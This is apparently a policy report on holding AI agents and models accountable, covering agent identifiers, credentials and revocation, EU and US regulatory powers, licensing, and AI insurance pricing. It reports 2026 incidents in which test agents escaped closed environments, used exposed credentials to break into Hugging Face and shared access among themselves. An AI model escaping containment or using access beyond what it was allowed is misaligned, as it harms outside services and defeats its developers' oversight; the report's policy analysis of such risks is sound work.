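A plain number would be easy to copy, so the agent should prove its identity with a digital signature. The company that runs the agent signs each request the agent sends with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key, which anyone can have. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025, so signing already works in practice.

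An AI agent's identifier is of little use unless somebody can use it to find out who is responsible for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the link between an agent and a legal person "identity binding". A registry could check that person's identity once and then issue identifiers for their agents. As with many vehicle registers, a stranger might see only a reference number and a contact address, while the police or a court could obtain the name.

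In ordinary use, the developer of the model, the business that deploys it and the user who gave it the task may all be responsible for an agent. A registry would have to list them separately, because a website owner reporting spam needs to contact the deployer, while reports of a fault in the model itself should go to the developer. In the tests at OpenAI, the same company filled all three roles.

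An activity log records what an agent did, when, and under which identifier. The agent must not be able to change the log, so the company that runs the agent and the service that the agent uses should each keep their own. Having two logs helped in the Hugging Face case, which the companies solved by matching entries. Logs can also reveal an incident months later, as Anthropic's search showed. But logs only help if somebody reads them, and companies currently decide for themselves what to keep and for how long.

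An agent needs credentials to use an email account, a bank or a code repository. A well-designed credential specifies what the agent may do and expires after a set time, perhaps an hour, which limits the damage if it is stolen. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using other people's credentials that were exposed on the internet and still worked. Short-lived credentials would probably have expired before the agents found them. Many online services already issue short-lived credentials to ordinary software, but they also issue long-lived ones because those are more convenient.

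A revocation list contains credentials that have been cancelled before they expire. Before acting on each request from an agent, a service checks the list and refuses if the agent's credential is on it. Web browsers have long used similar lists for the certificates that prove a website's identity. The service should do the check because an agent that has gone wrong can't be trusted to check itself.

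A government or company could also issue its permission to deploy an AI system as a file that software can read. The file might name the approved model version, the permitted tasks, the expiry date and the authority that can suspend the permission. Each service would check this file along with the agent's own credential. Like a Californian robotaxi permit, the file would limit how the system may operate, but the system would stop working outside those limits instead of only being in breach of them. If the file named a version, a software update would also need fresh approval, which California does not require for robotaxis. Such files are still only a proposal.

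### An agent stopped halfway

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 200 supplier invoices. The agent starts at 10:00 and makes four payments a minute, so it would finish at 10:50. Its credential allows payments of up to £5,000 each to suppliers on an approved list.

At 10:12, one supplier sees that the agent has paid her twice. She finds the agent's identifier on the payment and looks it up in the registry, which lists the company's emergency contact. The company checks its log, sees that the agent is duplicating payments, and revokes the credential at 10:20. By then the agent has made 80 payments. How many more it makes depends on how the bank checks credentials.

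| How the bank checks | When payments stop | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list, before every payment | 10:20 | 80 |
| A copy of the list, next updated at 10:25 | 10:25 | 100 |
| No list, but credentials expire every 15 minutes | 10:30 | 120 |
| No list, and credentials last an hour | 10:50, when the agent finishes | 200 |

A one-hour expiry doesn't help here, because the agent finishes the job before the hour is up. For expiry to limit a fast agent, the credential has to last for much less time than the task takes. The supplier and the company also took eight minutes to revoke the credential after noticing the problem, and the agent made 32 payments in that time. A bank that automatically paused duplicate payments would have done better than any of the four arrangements.

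Even after revocation, the company still has to recover the duplicate payments and pay the remaining suppliers. Chan, Wei and colleagues therefore include rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, among the tools that agents will need. The bank might hold each payment for an hour before making it final, though this would slow payments.

The company must also find out whether the agent has passed its access to others. OpenAI's agents shared credentials through their message board, so cancelling one agent's identity would not have stopped the rest. Revoking a credential should also revoke any credentials derived from it. Some agents also need permission to finish safely. A robotaxi that stopped immediately when its credential was revoked could block a fire engine, so it should be able to pull over first.

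### What is in use

Most components of a system that a victim could rely on already exist. Signed requests, expiring credentials and revocation are established technology, and developers keep logs of their own agents. But there is still no common identifier that any website can read, no registry that covers agents from different companies, and no duty for services to check them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most had no documented practice of telling outsiders that they were AI. Only a minority gave websites a stable way to recognise them, and some imitated ordinary human browsing.

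In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a plan to adapt existing identity and authorisation standards so that an organisation can tell which agent is acting and on whose behalf. NIST's standards can make identifiers compatible, but they are generally voluntary, so it would take a law or pressure from customers to make companies use them.

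### Objections

Criminals will not register their agents, or will steal registered agents' identifiers. Websites could limit what unidentified agents do, for example by letting them read pages but not publish software or move money. To do this, a website must be able to tell an agent from a person, which becomes harder as agents get better at using ordinary browsers. Identifiers are more promising for accidents, because every incident described here came from an established company that would have had good reason to comply.

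Even so, identifiers alone would not have prevented the incidents. The agents were meant to stay inside closed test environments, so nobody would have given them outside credentials. They would have reached Hugging Face unidentified or posing as the people whose credentials they had found. To keep them out, Hugging Face would have had to refuse all such visitors, including many legitimate users. A simpler measure, having each developer publish an emergency contact and the network addresses its tests use, might have helped more, because a victim could at least have asked the right company quickly.

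Identification could also have helped Hugging Face defend itself. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but its requests were blocked because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use an open-weights model instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access.

The privacy objection is that if an ordinary user's AI assistant shows the same identifier to her doctor, her bank and a political forum, the three could combine their records of her. Assistants could avoid this by using a different identifier for each service, with only the registry able to connect them. The registry would then attract hackers and governments, so it would need strict rules on disclosure.

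Checking a revocation list can also reveal to whoever runs it where an agent is acting. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for websites, shut down its live checking service in 2025 partly because such checks could expose people's browsing. A service can instead download the whole list at intervals, but in the invoice example, a five-minute wait for the next copy let through another 20 payments. It seems reasonable to accept that delay for reading web pages and require live checks for large payments.

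Large platforms might use identification to keep out competitors. A company that runs both a popular shop and a shopping agent could decide that only its own agent is trustworthy. Open standards and a choice of registries would reduce this danger but might not remove it, because somebody still has to decide which registries to accept. The web, for example, has many certificate issuers, but a few makers of browsers and operating systems largely determine which ones devices accept. A rule that platforms must admit any agent meeting a published standard would address the problem more directly.

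Finally, a company can replace a revoked agent in seconds with a new copy that has a clean identifier and the same fault, whereas a banned driver remains the same person. Sanctions therefore have to apply to the registered party and the model version as well as the individual agent. If three agents running the same version fail in the same way, the registry could suspend that version until the developer fixes it. An owner could still register again through a new company. Checking who controls each company would make this harder, and requiring a deposit or insurance policy would make it expensive to do repeatedly.

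## Government powers over AI models in the EU and the United States

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand that a developer take an AI model off the European market. The power comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. California and New York have also passed laws on the most advanced models, but these mainly make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Some American bills would make developers get permission first.

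The AI Act has separate rules for finished products and for the models inside them. A high-risk AI system is a product for a sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants or prioritising emergency calls. A general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones, have extra duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

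### High-risk systems

Under Article 72 of the Act, the company that makes a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life, following a written plan. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, slightly relaxed the rules for this plan. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for it and must instead publish guidance by September 2027.

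The company must also report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but not near misses. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for most other incidents. These periods start when the company or its customer learns of the incident.

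The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the risk is serious, it can order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which also takes the product back from people who already have it. It can also order either one for persistent paperwork faults, such as missing technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*.

It is doubtful whether much of this applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the main duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. *Article 113*, in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, gives the amended timetable. The timetable does not postpone the chapter on monitoring and incident reports, so on paper that chapter has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that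 determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, and until they apply, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor.

### A death and its deadlines

Suppose that in early 2028 an ambulance service starts using a new AI system to rank emergency calls. The system gives a man with chest pains a low priority, and he dies. On 1 March the service finds the ranking in its records and tells the company that made the system.

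| Date | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The maker replies, or the ambulance service takes over its reporting duties |
| 11 March | The national authority receives a report of the death |
| 18 March | The authority takes measures, if the report came on the last permitted day |

The 24-hour rule in the first row comes from the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The maker has to report as soon as it suspects that its system contributed to the death, with ten days as the outer limit. It can send an incomplete report first. While it investigates, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This protects evidence but could discourage a quick fix like OpenAI's for GPT-4o.

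If everyone used all the time allowed, the authority would respond 17 days after the discovery. In that time, a system that ranked 1,000 calls a day and got one in 2,000 dangerously wrong would make eight or nine more such errors. The maker could prevent them by switching the system off on the first day, and the Act expects the maker to take corrective action itself. It is less certain that the ambulance service would have checked the ranking at all, since patients with chest pains sometimes die even when the ambulance comes quickly.

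Suppose also that the fault lay in a general-purpose model that the maker had bought from a large developer. Withdrawing the ambulance system would leave the same model in use in other products. The national authority must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, and the developer has its own duty to report.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act covers models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The article sets no number of days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, fills this in. The deadlines for models come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide for companies:

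| Incident | High-risk system | Model, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Most other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

Developers who have not signed the code must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. Under the code, a developer that reports a serious incident must include related patterns from its monitoring, which can cover near misses. Developers do not have to report a near miss that is unconnected to a serious incident.

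After an incident, the European Commission can request documents and evaluate the model itself. Under *Article 93*, it can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

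The Commission can also negotiate first and make the developer's promises binding. Unlike a national authority dealing with a high-risk system, it has no seven-day deadline to act on a model.

The conditions for withdrawal are oddly loose. The Commission must evaluate a model and find "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk before it asks the developer to reduce that risk. For withdrawal, the same article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would surely challenge a withdrawal in court, and judges would probably want stronger evidence than the article requires.

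The AI Office has firmer powers over a product such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the system and the model. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office can inspect premises, order a company to keep data, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company disobeys. For the same €20 billion company, that is about €2.7 million a day. The office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the company.

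### The first test of the Act

The Commission's first serious case came from the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. If the Hugging Face break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI had to report it by 25 July, five days after the company linked its agents to the attack.

The Commission depends on developers to report themselves, as California's DMV does with robotaxi companies. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about another incident. In that incident, in May, the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code.

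OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents about the summer's incidents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments they cannot break out of.

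On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

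If the investigations open in December, they will start about five months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways two days after the last reported incident. But Waymo already held a permit that the DMV could restrict, and the DMV knew what it wanted to stop, while the Commission first has to establish whether the law covers what happened.

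### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The companies have a good argument based on the Act's wording. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that a separate article also puts such models outside the law's scope. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. Most of the models that broke into outside systems had not been placed on the market.

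The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 offers some support for this view because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

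Internal use can also make a model subject to the law. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. So a developer whose staff use a powerful new model for their daily work may already have to meet the duties in Article 55. It is harder to argue that a security test puts a model into service.

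The Commission's reading is strongest for a model that the developer later releases, since the test is then an early part of that model's life, and weakest for one that never goes on sale. OpenAI, for example, locked away the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the companies are right, the Act could fail to cover a model that is too dangerous to release.

The amended timetable delayed the article on fines for model developers until 2 August 2026, after the break-ins. A developer could argue, as a second defence, that the Commission can't fine it for what it did before that date, though any failure that continued into August would be easier to punish.

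Even if the argument were won, withdrawal would be of little use in these cases, because there is nothing to take off the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made a related point to Soares: a provider can say that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He would prefer regulators to specify what they may require during testing, which could include cutting off internet access until the developer has solved its safety problems. Cutting off access would at least address how the agents got out.

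There seems to be no public record of any authority ordering a developer to withdraw a frontier model on safety grounds. The nearest precedents come from privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. The authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. OpenAI restored the service after making changes, and people in other countries could use it throughout.

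### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

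SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but OpenAI might still have had to report it under the deception category, though that is arguable. It would not matter whether the model was on the market, because the law's reporting requirement does not depend on a release.

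New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

There are no public figures on the reports received under either law. California's first annual summary is due in 2027, and it will be anonymised, so it may not show which developer had an incident. Both laws give officials information, but neither sets up a permit that the state could suspend. Any power to stop a model would have to come from another source.

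Bills in Congress would grant that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals that would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a problem during testing. None of the three has become law.

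### A licence that a state could revoke

A bill in the New York State Legislature, A3356, would create a licence much like a doctor's. The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* would forbid anyone to operate a high-risk AI system in the state without permission from the secretary of state. A licence would last until its holder gave it up or the secretary suspended or revoked it, and the public could look up who held one.

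The bill requires no exam. An applicant would list the company's officers and the system's known uses. The secretary could refuse a licence over the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness", which resembles a check on a person more than on software. Most evidence about the system itself would come later, from the state's periodic reviews of its code and results and from yearly risk reports by an outside board of at least five people.

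The secretary could revoke a licence for failing to file reports, breaking the law's other rules or not paying money owed. Causing harm is not a separate ground, although the secretary could rely on any fact that would have justified refusing the licence. If there was a substantial risk of public harm, the secretary could suspend a licence without a hearing for up to 30 days while investigating, which is several times longer than the whole GPT-4o episode lasted.

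A3356 imposes a wider reporting duty than EU law does. A licence holder must notify the state when its system malfunctions for long enough that it harmed somebody or could have, so some near misses count. But most systems need a licence only for operation, and only autonomous weapons need one for development, so an agent that escaped during a test would fall into much the same gap as in Europe.

Upgrades would need the secretary's written consent. She would have 30 business days (about six weeks) to answer and could extend this by another 30 business days. If she did not answer, the developer could go ahead. A rewrite that amounted to a new version could take 180 business days (more than eight months) before any extension.

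These rules apply to changes in "source code", a term that fits modern AI poorly. Further training, which made GPT-4o sycophantic, changes the numbers inside a model and can leave its program code unchanged. Unless a court read the term broadly, the rules might not cover the kind of update that most needs review.

### Should AI developers need a licence?

The main argument for licensing is that it shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Under the AI Act, a developer may sell a model until the Commission finds grounds to stop it. Under a licence that requires evidence of safety, the developer has to satisfy the regulator before selling the model, and it stays off the market if the evidence is ambiguous. This matters most for harm that is hard to count, such as a chatbot's effect on people with delusions, because a regulator might wait years for proof.

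A licence also gives the regulator a permission it can easily withdraw, as Waymo's freeway ban showed. If the licence covered training and internal testing, it would end the dispute over research. With an open-weights model, the regulator would have to act before release.

The usual objection to licensing is that it protects established companies. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI. Critics suspected that he wanted to keep out competitors. A3356 could have that effect. The bill covers software that helps any government agency make decisions, and the yearly report must list "all possible use cases", however unlikely, which nobody could do for a chatbot. A large company could pay lawyers to produce an acceptable report, but a start-up might give up. The bill's advisory council would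 have four seats for the AI industry and none reserved for independent researchers.

The objection is weaker against a licence limited to the few companies that build frontier models, because they already spend far more on training than an application would cost. Such a licence could still delay new competitors, particularly if the regulator came to treat existing developers' methods as the only safe ones.

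Regulators' lack of expertise is a bigger problem. OpenAI's own staff misjudged the GPT-4o update, and a state official reading an application would know much less. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. A regulator without enough experts may approve whatever it receives, which could give the public false confidence. It may also refuse too many applications and keep useful systems from people who would benefit.

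Governments are also slow. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 on reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared eight weeks late, and the guidance was only a draft. Under A3356, a developer that releases several models a year could spend much of the year waiting, and so could users who needed a safety fix.

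Much of that delay is avoidable. A licensing law could let developers withdraw or repair a model without approval, and require approval only for versions that are more capable or have more access to other systems. That line is hard to draw. Under A3356, a change to the way a system makes decisions needs consent, while a "minor" modification or an error correction does not, and OpenAI would probably have called its sycophantic GPT-4o update minor.

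## Insurance for AI systems

Insurers can put pressure on AI companies without a new law. French car insurers raise a driver's premium after each at-fault accident, and an insurer could do the same to a company whose AI keeps causing harm. In 2026 insurers rarely do this. They are still working out which of their policies cover AI, and few AI systems have a claims record that insurers could use to set a price.

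The closest case comes from car insurance. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade cut its per-mile rate by about 50% for miles driven by Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla's Data* (2026). Lemonade gets the mileage directly from the car, so it can price manual and automated miles separately. It first offered the discount in Arizona and later added Oregon, Indiana and Colorado, according to EMARKETER's *Lemonade's Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance*.

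Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) calls Tesla's FSD driver assistance, so its safety record partly reflects the person supervising it. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, and if they do so mostly on easy roads, those miles will look safer regardless of how much the software helps. Lemonade expects to cut rates further as Tesla updates the software, but that is a forecast. Under experience rating, it would wait for claims data before changing rates. Tesla's customers pay the premiums, so if an update made the cars drive worse, Tesla would lose money only when buyers noticed.

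### What companies can buy

Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, has covered unexpected errors in AI models since 2018 through a product called aiSure, which it describes as suited to frequent, small losses. In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began using aiSure to offer AI developers up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). The policy pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

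Suppose a developer promises a bank that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. Before setting a price to insure that promise, an insurer can test the software on old payments already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. This is harder to do for a chatbot, which has no single accuracy figure.

Other policies cover legal liability. Testudo, which sells insurance backed by the Lloyd's of London market, covers businesses that use other companies' generative AI but does not yet insure AI developers. Its policy covers injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and financial losses from wrong answers, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, an American association of insurance agents. Testudo promises no "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes the policy easier to buy but gives Testudo less information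 for setting the price.

Armilla, another firm with Lloyd's backing, covers inaccurate outputs and the actions of AI agents. The insurer Chaucer pairs this with its own policy for hacking and technology failures, according to Reinsurance News.

A third approach ties insurance to a test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm, maintains a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and sells insurance alongside it. To be certified, a company must pass an audit of its safeguards, and its agent must reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. LRQA, an auditing firm that works with AIUC, reports that the tests include thousands of simulated attacks. It also says certification "unlocked" an insurance policy for the voice agents of ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI speech.

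*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares AIUC-1 with older standards. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), such as filters that check whether an answer has a source. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. Trout works for AIUC and discloses the conflict of interest. The co-authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers.

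A quarterly retest makes sense for a product that changes with every update. But it is still an exam, and an agent can pass thousands of simulated attacks and then fail in a situation nobody simulated. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents as they work, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Each blocked action would be a near miss, so Harbor could learn about a dangerous agent before anyone made a claim.

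None of these policies is very large. Trout and colleagues put the highest limit for a standalone AI policy at $50 million, and describe the products as expensive and often narrow. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), an insurers' think tank, over 90% of firms saw a need for AI cover and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though their answers didn't commit them to paying.

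### What insurers exclude

Most businesses have no insurance policy specifically for AI, so after an accident involving AI they would turn to their ordinary insurance. Much of that insurance neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026, a risk the insurers had taken on without charging for it.

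Some are now removing it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026:

| Form | Policy | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
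| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition covers both a chatbot that only writes answers and an agent that writes code and uses it to delete a customer's files. The agent can do far more damage, so Trout and colleagues suggest that new policies should distinguish the two.

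The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. As Big I quotes it, the wording excludes "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, so a business could lose cover because of a supplier's AI.

It is hard to tell how many policies now contain such exclusions. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's forms immediately. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) found in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions.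 But in November Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, 2026).

An exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so unlike a higher premium, it doesn't reward care. But it leaves both to pay for their own mistakes, which may make them more cautious about using AI at all.

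Victims' insurance can have gaps too. Most cyber policies cover an attack only if it involves an unauthorised human attacker or malicious code that a human deployed, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the attack did not clearly meet either condition. Hugging Face has not disclosed any insurance claim.

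### How an insurer learns from claims

An insurer that prices a policyholder by her record has to decide how much of the record is luck. Actuaries often use a credibility formula:

*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

*n* is the number of years in her record, and *Z* is the weight the insurer gives that record. The remaining weight, 1 − *Z*, goes to the average for similar policyholders. The constant *k* is the number of years at which her record and the average count equally. It is large when claims are mostly luck and small when policyholders differ substantially in their underlying risk.

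Suppose drivers average 0.05 claims a year and *k* is 20 years. A driver with two claims in ten years has averaged 0.2 claims a year. Her *Z* is 10/30, or one third, so the insurer expects ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅔ × 0.05 = 0.10 claims a year from her, twice the average for all drivers.

Now suppose that companies with a customer-service AI average 0.2 claims a year. A year of data is more informative when claims are more frequent, so let *k* be five. One company has had no claims in two years, so its *Z* is 2/7. But if it switched to a new model four months ago, perhaps only those four months are very informative about the system it runs today.

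| Policyholder | Relevant record | *Z* | Expected claims per year | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 years, two claims | 0.33 | 0.10 | 100% higher |
| Driver | 10 years, no claims | 0.33 | 0.033 | 33% lower |
| AI system, same model throughout | 2 years, no claims | 0.29 | 0.14 | 29% lower |
| AI system, new model | 4 months, no claims | 0.06 | 0.19 | 6% lower |

The new model eliminates most of the discount. An insurer could give the older model's record partial weight if the two models were similar, but it would need to know how similar they were.

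These figures are invented, and a real insurer would struggle to replace them with real ones. To estimate the average and *k*, it needs several years of claims from many comparable companies. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. So the insurer of a customer-service AI has little data from which to calculate an average.

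According to Trout and colleagues, valuable claims data can also take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, while the length of task that an agent can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the length grows eightfold during a one-year delay.

They therefore propose pricing AI insurance mainly by tests. The insurer would measure how often a system fails at its ordinary work and how much damage it does under attack, then multiply by how heavily the company uses it. In experience rating for drivers, insurers use the driver's record to correct for what the licensing exam missed. An AI system's record is too thin for that, so its insurer would rely on another exam.

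Insurers have set prices with almost no past claims before. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 years. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

### One fault, a thousand claims

A popular AI system accumulates operating time quickly, but all its copies share one model. A thousand copies working for a week provide about 19 years of operation, nearly enough for a driver's own record to count as much as the average. If the model misreads a certain kind of contract, though, every copy that meets such a contract may make the same mistake. The thousand copies show how the model handles a wide range of work, but they don't provide a thousand independent chances to discover a fault that appears only under rare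 conditions.

The same sharing makes large losses more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. How far a year's losses typically stray from that figure, measured by the standard deviation, depends on whether the businesses fail separately or together:

| How faults occur | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Possible in a very bad year |
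|---|---|---|---|
| Every business fails separately | $10 million | $3.1 million | About $21 million |
| Mostly separately, but with a 1-in-1,000 chance that all fail together | $10 million | $31 million | $1 billion |
| Always together | $10 million | $99 million | $1 billion |

In the first row, claims are independent, so the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9 and the standard deviation, in millions of dollars, is √9.9, or 3.1. If all fail together, the loss is either zero or $1 billion, and the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or 99. In the middle row, a shared fault causes only a tenth of the expected loss but multiplies the variance by 100. The insurer's average loss per customer is then as uncertain as if it had ten independent customers instead of 1,000.

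Past claims would give little warning of a shared fault. In most years the insurer in the middle row would see about nine unrelated claims. It would have only one chance a year to observe the shared fault, however many businesses it covers. Ten years without such a fault would rule out only yearly probabilities above 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

Sharing on this scale is realistic, because three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply over 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on. Many businesses keep a second developer's model as a backup, but this helps much less when the first model gives wrong answers that nobody notices than when it stops working.

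Insurers protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. These measures are prudent, but the exclusion removes cover for the failures a business can do least to prevent. It may also lead to disputes, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the business's own settings caused a loss.

### Should developers have to buy insurance?

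*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues for insurance in response to proposals that developers hire government-licensed private auditors. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects developers to choose lenient auditors, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer has more reason to assess risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much.

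Insurance would also make liability matter more. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, whether its model does $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion. If it must insure against larger harms, it pays for some of that extra risk in advance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which Weil thinks it could do without judging AI models itself. Insurers would reassess a developer after a major change, such as a new training run or a release of open weights. Weil would consider the system to be working as intended if a developer couldn't afford the premium.

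Compulsory insurance would then resemble a licence that insurers could revoke. Oil tankers already work this way. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that tankers need insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to insurance, they could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. But those tankers did not lose their cover for sailing badly, and there is a similar danger that insurers might drop a careful AI developer because a rival's accident had frightened them.

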